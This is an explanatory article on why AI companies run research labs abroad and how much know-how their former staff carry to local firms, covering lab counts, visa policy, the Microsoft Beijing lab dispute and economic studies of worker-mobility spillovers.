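# Overseas research labs of AI companies and the transfer of capability through trained people

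## What is an overseas AI lab, and what can people carry that papers cannot?

An overseas AI lab is a research site that an AI company runs outside its home country. Two examples owned by American companies are Google DeepMind's London headquarters and Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998. Companies open such labs mainly to hire people they could not otherwise get, but many of those people later leave. A lab's alumni, meaning anyone who once worked, interned or held a fellowship there, may join local firms, found companies or teach in the lab's host country. They take skills that the lab's published papers do not convey.

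Researchers and officials disagree about how much capability moves through trained people. They have studied and debated the case of China most, but the same question arises wherever a company trains researchers abroad.

What people can learn at a lab depends on the work it does. *Mapping U.S. Multinationals’ Global AI R&D Activity* (Heston and Zwetsloot, 2020) distinguishes basic research, which pursues foundational breakthroughs in AI, from applied research, which applies AI research to a known problem, and experimental development, which produces prototypes and products. Many labs mix these. Google's team in Bangalore, for example, set out to do everything from fundamental research to apps. Facebook's AI research group described most of its work as purely academic, while Microsoft planned its AI centre in Taiwan for engineering and ruled out basic science there. An engineer leaving the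 Taiwan centre might know a lot about turning a model into a product but very little about inventing a new one.

### The 2020 map

Heston and Zwetsloot wrote their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They searched company websites and news reports for every lab where Facebook, Google, IBM or Microsoft did AI research and development, and checked the lists with company representatives. They found 62 labs in 17 countries as of October 2019, 23 of them Google's. Twenty were in the United States and 42, or 68 percent, were abroad. European countries hosted 19 percent of all the labs, China and Israel 10 percent each, and India 8 percent. Africa had four labs and Latin America had none.

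On those figures American AI research had mostly left America. The staff figures point the other way. Using LinkedIn profiles from May 2020, Heston and Zwetsloot counted the AI staff of six companies, the same four plus Amazon and Apple, and found 68 percent of them in the United States. The San Francisco and Seattle areas alone held 46 percent. (That both headline numbers are 68 is a coincidence.)

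Much of the gap probably comes from differences in lab size, because the first count includes each lab once, however many people it employs. Facebook's Paris lab opened with six researchers and later grew more than tenfold, but it would have counted as one lab throughout. A hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers in one lab at home and 50 in each of two labs abroad would have two thirds of its labs overseas but only about a tenth of its researchers.

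Company structure widens the gap further. In Montreal, Google had three separately named groups (Google Research, Google Brain and DeepMind), which count as three labs, though another company might have put the same people under one name. Amazon places its AI researchers in product teams and Apple does not publicly discuss its AI research, so both companies add to the staff count but not to the lab count. Heston and Zwetsloot could not exclude their staff because they had no staff numbers broken down by both company and location.

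The LinkedIn data also have problems. Employees counted as AI staff if their profiles listed at least one of 46 skills. These ranged from PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, to "data science" and "chatbots", so the count includes many people who do no research. It also misses anyone without a profile, and LinkedIn reached about 44 percent of the US population but 3 percent of China's. Heston and Zwetsloot expected the gap in coverage to be much smaller among employees of American multinationals, but sites with labs in or near Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen still appeared to have fewer than 500 AI staff each. The staff count is therefore least reliable for China, the country people argue about most, though its broad result is more reliable.

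Even if the LinkedIn data omitted half of the staff abroad but none of the staff in the United States, the American share would be about 52 percent.

When counting labs, Heston and Zwetsloot accepted whatever each company called a "lab" and whatever it called "AI", and they did not visit the sites. They warn that such names are often branding. Google once called some of its sites "AI centers" and later referred to groups doing the same work as Google Research locations.

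The labs' breakdown by type of work is more useful than either total for judging what alumni might have learned. Of the 62 labs, 41 did some basic research, and more than half did at least two types of work. About 85 percent of the labs in North America and Europe did some basic research. In other countries, such as India and Israel, a large majority of labs concentrated on applied research or development. Google's AI China Center was an exception, at least at its launch in 2017, when Google said it would focus on basic research.

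### Overseas sites in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 study did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, now two of the leading developers of AI models. Its entries for Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft date from 2019 and do not show what those companies run abroad today.

London has drawn the most activity. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States. It then had around 30 researchers there, and the London team was contributing to its coding assistant Codex and its model GPT-5.2, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* puts the company's total London staff at about 200, including customer support, policy and sales. These figures come from different announcements, but they suggest that only about one in seven of OpenAI's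 London employees was a researcher. The permanent office, due to open in 2027, will seat 544 people.

A larger share of Anthropic's London staff worked in research. In April 2026, a company executive said the office had more than 200 staff, including about 60 AI safety researchers (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion*, 2026). Anthropic has since taken space for 800 people. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI firms as a whole signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. Office space is a poor measure of research, though, because sales staff use it too.

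Zurich is smaller and more specialised. OpenAI started a research unit there in December 2024 with three people from Google DeepMind, to work on AI systems that combine text, images and sound. Anthropic describes its Zurich office as "research-focused", a label it did not give to Dublin, London or Tokyo in the same announcement. Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (November 2026) reported that the company would move into new premises there with room for about 150 people.

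Most of Anthropic's other foreign offices look commercial. By November 2025 the company had opened offices in Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru and was planning others in Paris and Munich (Anthropic, 2025). In May 2026 it added one in Milan, where the team's main job is to work with Italian companies and developers (Anthropic, 2026). Counting all of these offices as labs would distort the total in the same way as the 2019 lab count, but more severely.

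The word "lab" is still an unreliable guide to whether a site does research. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an "Applied AI Lab" in Singapore, its first outside the United States. It plans more than 200 technical jobs there over the next few years and a hub for forward-deployed engineers, who work inside customers' organisations to get existing models into use. Tolomia (2026) called it OpenAI's "first overseas research lab", although the company already had researchers in London. In October OpenAI announced a second applied lab, in Dublin, which Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, describes as a deployment unit rather than a research one. Such sites may well train more local people than a 30-person research group does, and OpenAI plans a training programme for deployment engineers in Singapore. But those people learn to apply models, which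 is a different skill from building them.

Google DeepMind is the oddest of these cases because it began as a London startup and became an American company's overseas lab when Google bought it in 2014, so the host country supplied much of the original know-how. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google gathered its AI leadership at its California headquarters during 2026. Those who moved there include Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google's AI research and operations, and Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads a key coding effort. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stayed in London as chairman, and Google says the city remains an important hub. So an overseas lab can send experienced people to the home country as well as release them into the host country.

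### What a paper leaves out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, engineers training a large language model watch the "loss", a number that measures how badly the model predicts text and that should fall steadily. Suppose the loss suddenly jumps three weeks into a run. The team can wait to see whether it recovers, go back to a saved copy of the model and skip the data that came just before the jump, or restart with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much the model changes at each step. None of these will help if the cause is a failing chip. Thousands of expensive processors are running while the team decides. An engineer who has seen ten such jumps can often make a good guess from the shape of the loss curve, but might struggle to explain how.

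The eventual paper may report the size of the model, the data and the final learning rate. It will probably include little about the settings the researchers tried on smaller models and abandoned, or the order in which they ruled out explanations for the jump. A reader can copy the recipe without knowing which changes to it are harmless and which will ruin a training run.

Some of this missing knowledge is secret rather than tacit. A company could easily put a list of failed experiments in an appendix, but leaves it out because it would save rivals money. An engineer's feel for a loss curve is tacit. Even an open company could not put it in an appendix, and a newcomer usually acquires it by working beside someone who has it. Alumni carry both kinds of knowledge. When a company publishes less, more of what it knows can reach outsiders only through people, including things it could have written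 down.

Know-how can also belong to a group. The founders of OpenAI's Zurich unit, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had worked together for years on scaling computer vision models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*. Hiring all three gave OpenAI a team with established working habits, which it could not have got by hiring one of them and reading the others' papers.

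### Who gains, and by what route

In economics, a spillover is knowledge that others gain from a company's research without paying its full value. If a lab spends millions finding out that a training method fails, and one of its engineers later joins a local firm and warns it against the method, the firm has received a spillover. But the firm pays the engineer's salary, which may be high enough to cover much of what the knowledge is worth. In that case the engineer captures part of the gain, and the firm benefits less than the amount of know-how transferred would suggest.

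How much a firm gains from what it hears also depends on its absorptive capacity, which is the ability of a firm or region to understand and use knowledge from outside. A firm that already trains models can immediately use advice about rescuing a large training run, but the advice is of little use to a firm with no computing cluster and no engineers to act on it. Alumni can raise this capacity, since someone who has built similar systems can tell colleagues which published results to trust and how to reproduce them. This makes it hard to separate the contributions of people and papers, since a firm may learn from a public paper only because it employs someone who knows how to interpret it.

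How fast know-how leaves a lab depends on its turnover as well as its size. If a lab keeps 60 researchers for an average of four years each, about 15 leave every year, and it has about 150 alumni after a decade. Who benefits depends on where they go. The Zurich three moved from one American-owned company to another, so no Swiss firm gained directly. The Straits Times gives a more local example. Simon Bouton, who oversaw DeepMind's operational staff, was reportedly planning to leave for CuspAI, a London startup. Managers like Bouton can also carry the skill of running a research organisation.

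Founding a company lets alumni build a whole organisation around what they know. David Silver, a distinguished researcher in DeepMind's London office, left in 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital. Few founders start with nearly that much, and even those with excellent judgement about training runs cannot use that judgement without money for computing.

Teaching reaches more people but passes on less to each. A lecture is fairly similar to a paper. Supervising a student's research is closer to working in a lab, because the supervisor sees the failed runs and can suggest what to try next. Company researchers can do this without leaving their jobs. Heston and Zwetsloot note that the director of Facebook's Seattle lab remained a professor at the University of Washington while running it.

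Alumni also stay in touch with former colleagues. A researcher at a local startup may ask an old teammate whether a strange result looks familiar and get a two-minute answer that saves a month of work. This is the hardest route to measure, because phone calls between friends usually leave no public trace, whereas job changes appear on LinkedIn and new companies appear in registers.

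## Why do companies open these labs, and why do critics object?

Companies say their overseas labs let them hire able researchers who do not want to move to the home country or cannot get a visa. Critics, who are mostly American and mostly concerned about China, object that a lab that hires the best people in a rival country also trains that country's workforce, which could be true even if the companies are right about hiring.

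### Going where the talent is

Companies say they open these labs to hire talented researchers. Heston and Zwetsloot collected several such statements, including one from Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who said of a group of new AI labs, "We're basically going where the talent is." A Google spokesperson said the company chose sites mainly for the researchers who already lived nearby or would be willing to move there. The managing director of Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) said Microsoft could not hire enough people in the United States and did not expect all the best researchers to come there. Bill Gates had called the Beijing lab a chance to tap China's "deep pool of intellectual talent", according to *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China* (Weise, 2024).

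Companies say publicly that they open these labs to hire talent, which is a more flattering reason than cheap labour. The labs' locations partly support this explanation. Of the regions with at least one AI lab in Heston and Zwetsloot's data, 38 percent also had one of the world's top 50 universities for AI. In Israel, Google reportedly drew half of its engineers from Tel Aviv University. Most of the regions had no such university, but some labs recruit from further away. Google's lab in Ghana and Microsoft's in Taiwan appear to hire across their wider regions, and a lab in any EU country can easily hire citizens of the others.

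If researchers want to move but can't get visas, easier visas would bring many of them to the home country and reduce the company's need for labs abroad, but they would change little for researchers who don't want to move. A Microsoft Research representative told Heston and Zwetsloot that the company would normally have hired some of its recruits in China and India to work in Redmond, Boston or New York, but they could not get visas. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, said that Canada organised immigration better than the United States did, but that this "didn't factor into" Facebook's decision to open in Montreal. The city's universities were already strong in machine learning, so Facebook had a reason to go there whatever the visa rules.

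Heston and Zwetsloot conclude that American companies would open fewer AI labs abroad if US immigration policy were less restrictive, but would still open some.

### Markets and costs

Companies also go abroad to sell their products. Some countries demand a local facility or partnership in exchange for market access, and even without such a demand, a local team can adapt products for local customers. Heston and Zwetsloot found little sign that this was a main motive for standalone AI labs, but they left out offices with only sales and product staff, which are the ones a company would open for that reason. A company that arrives to sell products may also start doing research there later. One study they cite found that most of the few foreign research centres doing basic research in China took it up only after they had built strong product development there.

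Critics of Microsoft give this motive more weight. Roger Cressey, a former National Security Council official, told The Dispatch that firms sometimes treat agreeing to Chinese policies as a condition of operating in such a large market (*Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). If Microsoft made that bargain, it has not earned much from it. China accounted for about 1.5 percent of the company's sales by early 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*, though we can't infer from that figure what Microsoft hoped for in 1998.

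Cost probably matters more than companies admit. A 2013 survey by the National Science Foundation found that US information technology companies spent nearly twice as much per research employee at home as abroad. Host governments sometimes add cheap offices, subsidised electricity or tax breaks. But low wages are of little use without people who can do the work, and analysts cited by Heston and Zwetsloot thought savings alone would not persuade a company to open a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both have research teams in Zurich, where salaries are high, so saving on salaries is unlikely to be their main reason for being there.

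### When companies cannot get visas

Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, measured how much visa restrictions matter by linking visa records to confidential government surveys of 2,263 US multinationals. Company statements cannot show the size of this effect. The study covers the H-1B, the most widely used US visa for skilled workers. Employers apply for it, and it lasts three years and can be renewed once. Congress caps the number of new H-1Bs for private companies. The annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and demand has exceeded it every year since.

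Glennon first used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. The first group was multinationals that had applied for many H-1Bs in 2001, relative to their US staff, and the second was multinationals that had applied for none. If the lower cap pushed jobs abroad, the first group should have expanded more at its foreign subsidiaries after 2004. It did, by 27 percent more than the second group. Foreign employment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the cut. An immigration lawyer told Glennon that clients had not expected the cut, so they are less likely to have changed their hiring in advance.

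One weakness of the comparison is that firms that relied on H-1Bs were often technology firms, which might have expanded in India and China anyway. Glennon adjusted for industry trends, firm size and other factors, and the effect remained. A second test avoids most of this problem by using the lotteries of 2007 and 2008, when so many applications arrived in the first days that the government chose among them at random. The average multinational in the sample won about half of its draws, but win rates varied widely, and firms that lost more often went on to hire more abroad. Glennon calculates that each unfilled H-1B position led to about 0.42 extra jobs at foreign affiliates, or 0.93 for firms already active in at least 15 countries.

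Suppose a company applies for ten visas and gets only five. On average, it will hire about two people abroad in place of the other five. Glennon found no sign that it would hire more Americans instead, so it grows by about seven people rather than ten. A very international company, such as Google or Microsoft, will replace nearly all five with hires abroad.

At affiliates that already existed, the extra jobs were all in research and development. The expansion was largest in China, India and Canada, probably for different reasons. In China and India a company can hire local engineers who would otherwise have applied for H-1Bs, since 85 percent of petitions were for workers from those two countries. In Canada it can often hire the same Indian or Chinese engineers under easier immigration rules. For anyone worried about a rival's workforce, it matters a great deal whether a Chinese engineer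 who is refused an American visa moves to Toronto or stays in Beijing. American visa limits seem to have led to some of both, so people who support the limits but oppose the Beijing labs may be supporting a policy that helps those labs grow.

Glennon's data cover multinationals of every kind and end in 2014, so they do not show how many of today's overseas AI labs exist because of visa restrictions.

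The rules have since become harsher. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 entry fee for H-1B workers. It renewed the fee a year later even though a court had blocked it (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*), and the renewal runs until September 21, 2027 (Sen, 2026, *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs*). In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a separate fee of $103,265, compared with a current cost of $2,000 to $10,000 per petition (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *US H-1B fee proposal may slow Indian IT hiring, push work offshore*). Bier (2026), in *DHS Is Adding Another $100K Tax on H-1B Visas*, criticised the proposal as a threat to American competitiveness.

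The evidence so far on how these fees affect offshoring consists of forecasts. Dhruvaraj expects them to push American firms to send more work abroad, and a Wharton economist cited by Osmonbekov (2026) in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* thinks they could. Smith (2026) reports in *Proposed $103,265 H-1B Is Changing Talent Acquisition Strategy* that chief executives and heads of personnel are rethinking how they recruit. In fiscal 2025, the last fiscal year before the fee, the government denied 2.8 percent of petitions for new employment, compared with 24 percent in 2018, according to NFAP's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025).

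A fee may also affect AI labs less than the cap did. Over a three-year visa, $100,000 adds about 3 percent to the cost of a researcher paid $1 million a year, but more than a quarter to the cost of an engineer paid $120,000. A company will pay it for the researcher but may well move the engineer's job to Bangalore. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded in London while these fees were in dispute, but the timing alone does not show that visas were the reason.

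### The economic case for research abroad

Some economists think companies should do research abroad even where visas are no obstacle. Branstetter, Glennon and Jensen (2019), in *The Rise of Global Innovation by US Multinationals Poses Risks and Opportunities*, compare it to manufacturing, where a poorer country can export a complex product by importing the most advanced parts. A new research team in India or China can import expertise in the same way. Its engineers are good but have little experience at the frontier, so the company connects them to experienced colleagues elsewhere through staff exchanges and regular video calls. More people can then work on hard problems, which benefits American companies and the world economy.

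They also argue that Americans need not fear a loss of research at home. US multinationals raised their foreign research spending from about $15 billion in 1997 to $56 billion in 2015, yet they did 83 percent of their research in the United States, down from 92 percent in 1989. Five rich countries (Britain, Germany, Japan, France and Canada) hosted 74 percent of the foreign research in 1989 but only 43 percent by 2014.

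Critics could cite the same brief, in which Branstetter and colleagues found that teams in developing countries relied heavily on foreign inventors at first and gradually learned to work without them. The economists count this as a success because the company ends up with a stronger team, but critics fear that team members will later take their skills to local firms. American inventors did keep contributing, however, and the economists' measure of reliance on them generally stayed above 30 percent even in the oldest lines of research. These figures cover only work inside multinationals, so they do not show how much expertise left with departing staff. The economists also treat tension between the United States and China as a danger to this system of research, and do not try to estimate any military advantage China might gain from it.

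### The case against the labs

American officials had begun to worry about this by 2018, when the National Defense Strategy warned that rivals would have access to technology from private companies. In the best-known accusation, General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee in March 2019 that Google's work in China was "indirectly benefitting the Chinese military", then added that "indirect" might be too weak and that it was "more of a direct benefit". The transcript is in *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), from Senator Hawley's office.

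The remark carried weight because of Dunford's rank. President Trump repeated the charge on Twitter, as IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* recounts, and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Google's chief executive asking for a public account of the company's work in China (Senator Hawley's office, 2019). Google disputed the charge. The episode is very weak evidence that overseas labs train a rival's workforce. Dunford named no technology or project in the exchange, nobody mentioned researchers or training, and much of the discussion concerned Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, which is a different grievance.

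*Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American technology policy group, is the fullest criticism of Microsoft's lab in China. The paper points out that several top engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose language model surprised the industry in January 2025, had developed their skills at the lab. It says the lab trained thousands of scientists and engineers and became a "finishing school for China's tech elite", with alumni among the founders and senior staff of ByteDance, SenseTime, Alibaba and Baidu.

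The foundation also accuses Microsoft of supplying tools useful to China's military and surveillance, and of obeying Chinese censors. These accusations are separate from the training claim, which could be true even if Microsoft had refused every request from the Chinese government. A list of famous names isn't enough to support the training claim, because someone who "passed through" a lab may have spent a summer or ten years there, and may already have been exceptional on arrival.

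In January 2024, Senator Hawley called for Microsoft to close its lab in China. "No American company should be partnering with China in any way on AI," he wrote on social media. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, had warned Microsoft that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI for "evil techno-totalitarian purposes". Others object because Microsoft is now a leader in AI. AJ Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity director, told The Dispatch that selling ordinary software such as Word in China raises fewer difficulties, and that corporate responsibility becomes much harder as Microsoft moves towards the cutting edge of AI.

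When Weise reported that Microsoft was debating the lab's future, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said the company was as committed as ever to the lab and had not discussed closing it. A spokesperson also told The Dispatch that Microsoft fully complied with US law, including export controls and sanctions. That answers an accusation of lawbreaking, but a company can obey every export rule and still train engineers who later join its competitors. Townhall's *The US-China Crossroads* (2025) cites the fact that Microsoft was still advertising jobs in China in October 2025 as proof that the company has yet to choose a side.

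### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Some of this dispute is about loyalty, which data can't settle. Much of the rest is about what know-how researchers take with them when they leave. Critics assume that a former Microsoft engineer brings a Chinese employer know-how it could not have got otherwise. Defenders can answer that such labs publish much of their work, and that a team's shared know-how may not leave with one engineer. A list of alumni and their new job titles can't show which side is right.

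The talent argument also creates a problem for the critics. If Microsoft went to Beijing because the researchers there were already outstanding, many of them might have risen to the top of Chinese companies without its help. One industry expert quoted by Heston and Zwetsloot thought that China's AI industry would have risen significantly later without MSRA. This is a weaker claim than saying it would not have risen at all, but even a two-year delay could matter a lot in a field that moves this fast.

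Both countries may gain from a lab, in which case the dispute is over which gains more. A company's decision to keep a lab open is poor evidence of this. Microsoft will keep a lab open if it is worth more to Microsoft than it costs, and that calculation leaves out any harm to American security. A lab can therefore be good for the company but bad for its home country, though it can benefit both if the company brings enough ideas and people home.

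The two sides also disagree about whether limits would work. Closing the Beijing lab would stop it from training new people, but it would also put a large share of its staff, more than 300 scientists and engineers by The Dispatch's count, on the Chinese job market at once, unless they agreed to move abroad. In 2023 rumours spread in China that Microsoft would move the whole lab to Vancouver. If it had, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance could have hired those who refused to leave China.

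## How much know-how moves when a trained worker changes employer?

For decades, economists have studied the know-how that departing workers, mostly in factories, take with them, because governments often try to attract foreign companies in the hope that local firms will learn from them. Economists have a theory of when trained workers leave and several estimates of what the new employer gains. Studies of AI workers are newer and measure knowledge less directly.

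### An auction for the trained worker

*Foreign Direct Investments and Spillovers through Workers' Mobility* (Fosfuri, Motta and Rønde, 1998) models the competition for a trained worker as an auction. A multinational with a better technology opens a subsidiary abroad and trains a local worker to use it. In the model, people can learn the technology only through in-person training, so the multinational initially has a monopoly. Then a local firm realises that it could get the technology by hiring the worker. Both firms make an offer, and the worker takes the higher one.

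Suppose the multinational earns 10 if the worker stays. If the worker leaves for a local firm, competition from that firm cuts the multinational's earnings to 7, and training a replacement costs another 1, which leaves 6. The multinational will therefore bid up to 4 to keep the worker. The local firm can outbid it only if the technology would earn the local firm more than 4.

The winner only has to match the loser's top bid. Against the weaker rival, the multinational keeps the worker by paying 3 above the ordinary wage. A lab that loses nobody can therefore still benefit the host country through higher pay. The stronger rival hires the worker for 4 and keeps 1 of the 5 it earns. Know-how has moved, but the local firm has paid for most of it, so only the remaining 1 is a spillover in the strict sense.

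In this model the worker moves only if the two firms together would earn more than the multinational would alone, which is 10. With the stronger rival they would earn 11 (6 plus 5), and with the weaker one 9 (6 plus 3). Firms that sell the same product to the same customers usually won't meet this condition, because competition pushes down their prices. A search company's lab should therefore lose people more easily to a maker of medical software than to another search company.

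The rival will also bid little for a worker whose skill depends on something only the multinational owns. A firm with 200 chips, for example, has little use for an engineer who specialises in training runs across tens of thousands.

A company can also avoid the problem by not training anyone. Fosfuri and colleagues cite IG Farben, the leading German chemical company after the First World War, which exported to Japan instead of investing there so that its know-how would not spread. An AI company could similarly keep its most valuable work at home. The economists doubted that fear of losing know-how often decides whether a company invests abroad.

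They also assumed that workers cannot pay for their own training. If workers can accept low wages at first, those low wages offset the raise the multinational gives them later, and the workers gain nothing overall. A graduate who takes a modest salary at a famous lab in the hope of a better job later makes roughly this bargain.

### Norwegian factories

The model gives no figure for how much a trained worker is worth to the new employer. *Is labor mobility a channel for spillovers from multinationals?* (Balsvik, 2009) used Norwegian registers that link workers to employers to follow about 450,000 manufacturing workers from 1990 to 2000. In that time, 14,400 moved from multinationals to local firms (those operating only in Norway). By 2000, 28 percent of local plants employed someone who had worked for a multinational in the previous three years, up from 11 percent in 1993, but these people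 were only 2.7 percent of the plants' workers.

Balsvik compared each plant with itself over time and found that when the share of workers with multinational experience rose, output rose by more than the plant's labour, machines and materials could explain. These workers contributed about 20 percent more than their colleagues, even after an adjustment for differences in ability.

Take a plant with 100 workers, ten of them from multinationals. Each of the ten does the work of 1.2 colleagues, so the plant has the equivalent of 102 workers. Output rises by less than 2 percent, because the plant has no more machines or materials than before. On Balsvik's estimates 1 percent more labour yields about 0.385 percent more output, so this plant produces about 0.8 percent more. Most plants had a much smaller share. Among those with any such workers the average was 2.8 percent, which works out at about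 0.2 percent more output. (Balsvik puts the average gain at 0.6 percent, but that appears to be the increase in effective labour.)

The difference in pay was much smaller than the difference in productivity. Workers who moved after at least three years at a multinational earned about 5 percent more than similar long-serving colleagues in the new plant. If an ordinary worker contributes 100 and earns 100, the newcomer contributes 120 and earns 105, so the employer gets 15 that it hasn't paid for. Balsvik interprets this gap as a spillover.

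The figure of 15 is uncertain because Balsvik's standard error implies a range of roughly 6 to 36 percent for the productivity premium. At the bottom of that range, nearly all the gain goes to the worker. New recruits may also be more productive than existing staff wherever they worked before. Those who came from other local firms looked about 8 percent more productive, although that estimate could be due to chance. Subtracting it would leave 13 or 14 percent for multinational experience itself.

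The finding on education is the biggest difficulty in applying this study to AI labs. Balsvik found a clear effect on productivity only for newcomers with less than 12 years of schooling. The estimate for better-educated newcomers was close to zero, but so imprecise that their true effect could be just as large. The overall result also came mainly from makers of machinery and equipment.

In Balsvik's Norwegian data, about two thirds of the workers who left a multinational's plant for another manufacturing job went to another multinational's plant, as did nearly three quarters of the university graduates. Some of these moves were transfers within one company. At the graduates' rate, a lab that loses 15 researchers a year would supply about four to local firms. But Balsvik counted Norwegian companies with operations abroad as multinationals. By that definition, an engineer who left Microsoft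 for Alibaba or ByteDance would not count as having joined a local firm. The low rate of moves to local firms in Norway is therefore no reason to expect few moves from foreign labs to China's big technology companies.

### Does the knowledge work in another industry?

Founders might pass on more than employees do, because they decide how the whole firm operates. Görg and Strobl (2002) tested this in *Spillovers from foreign firms through worker mobility*, using data on 204 domestic manufacturers in Ghana from 1991 to 1997. The data included whether each firm's owner or chairman had come directly from a multinational and, if so, in which industry.

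Thirteen owners had come from a multinational in the same industry, and their firms' productivity grew faster than that of other domestic firms. Nine owners had come from a multinational in a different industry, and their firms did no better than other domestic firms and on some measures did worse. Görg and Strobl conclude that the knowledge was largely specific to the industry. Formal training by a multinational made no detectable difference. We'd expect that if people learned mainly by doing the work, but only 14 owners had received such training.

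Experienced owners might be drawn to firms that are already productive, so Görg and Strobl repeated the test on firms that the owner or the owner's family had run from the start. The results barely changed, but they are still fragile, because the advantage for the 13 became statistically significant only after adjustments for schooling and earlier experience in the industry. The advantage was also largest for the least educated owners, and the published coefficients imply that it disappears at about ten or eleven years of schooling. Thirteen Ghanaian manufacturers are weak evidence about AI founders with doctorates, for whom these estimates, taken literally, would imply no gain.

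If know-how is most useful in the same industry, a multinational often has most reason to prevent the moves that would transfer the most. Nilsson Hakkala and Sembenelli looked for this pattern in Finland in *Multinationals, Competition and Productivity Spillovers through Worker Mobility* (2017), following 246,177 people who worked for multinational manufacturers in 1997. By 2004, only 1,748 had moved to a local firm in the same narrowly defined industry, while 11,305 had joined a local firm in a different industry and 33,636 had gone to another multinational.

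Moves within an industry were rarer where profit margins were thin, a sign of fierce competition. They were also rarer where the multinational was far more productive than local firms, perhaps because those firms could not make use of its workers. Both results fit the auction model, although the two economists do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

In the third of industries that spent most on research, they found that workers with multinational experience were 37 percent more productive than their colleagues, but they found no sign of a gain in the other industries. This is more encouraging than the Norwegian result for anyone who expects large transfers from AI labs, because the cutoff for the high-spending group was 2.55 percent of sales, and any AI lab spends far more than that on research.

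Most of the Finnish movers changed industry, including 92 percent of those who left high-tech multinationals for local firms in 1997. That fits poorly with the Ghanaian result unless some know-how is useful in several industries. *Foreign Investment and Domestic Productivity*, by Fons-Rosen, Kalemli-Ozcan and colleagues, offers a possible explanation. It finds that foreign investment helps local firms only where they use technologies similar to those of the foreign firms. An engineer who trains language models, for example, could use much the same skills at a bank as at a search engine company.

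### Tracking AI workers

Two recent studies examine AI workers directly. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used 460 million job records for 2010 to 2023 from Revelio Labs, which compiles employment histories. They identified about 1.2 million AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "TensorFlow".

For each of 3,502 listed American companies, Wang and colleagues then calculated the average share of staff working in AI at the firms its AI recruits had come from. A company that drew half of these recruits from a firm with 4 percent of its staff in AI and half from a firm with 2 percent would score 3 percent. Companies with higher scores had slightly higher sales than their capital, materials and staff would predict. The coefficient was 0.005, so doubling the score went with about 0.35 percent more sales. Once they allowed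 for the recruitment of other IT workers, the coefficient fell to 0.002, or about 0.14 percent more sales for a doubling.

One study describes AI spillovers as two to three times larger than those from traditional IT, after adjusting for the number of workers involved. Earlier studies found coefficients of 0.02 to 0.03 for IT, several times the AI figure, but IT workers made up about 2 percent of the workforce and AI workers only 0.2 percent. AI recruits may well bring more know-how per person, but their total effect in these data is small.

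Wang and colleagues argue that the kind of firm that trained the recruits matters most. The amount of AI work at those firms no longer made a clear difference once they accounted for how "flat" the firms were, meaning how few layers of management they had for their size. But their measure of flatness divides a firm's employees by its number of management levels, which can't exceed 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a startup with 60 people and three levels scores 20. The "flat" firms may therefore just be large ones, and the result would then mean that recruits from big companies are worth more.

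The study also leaves open whether hiring these workers caused the higher sales. It compares companies within broad industries, whereas Balsvik compared each company with its own past. A well-run company might attract people from AI-heavy employers and would have had high sales without them. Wang and colleagues tried to address this in two ways, one of which uses differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements. The effect remained positive both times, but they draw no conclusion from its size.

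*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map moves by AI workers between listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It ranks the firms with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. A firm scores highly if it hires from other firms that score highly.

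A rise of one standard deviation in a firm's score was associated with a market value about 2.3 percent higher the following year, after controlling for the size of its AI workforce. The association with earnings was weaker and may be due to chance. Li and colleagues also compared about 140 firms whose rank rose sharply with similar firms whose rank did not. The firms that rose were worth about 10 percent more in the years afterwards.

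Market value is a poor measure of know-how. A firm with good prospects attracts both investors and engineers, so its value could rise even if the engineers brought nothing useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their financial data do not directly capture knowledge transfer.

Their map is more informative about where AI workers go. The top tenth of firms received 73 percent of AI hires in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010, so much of what departing workers know probably goes to a few large employers. But the most central firms changed often, especially in Southeast Asia. On average, only 32 percent of them kept their position there from one year to the next, compared with 73 percent in the United States, so a local firm in Southeast Asia has a fair chance of becoming one of the most central.

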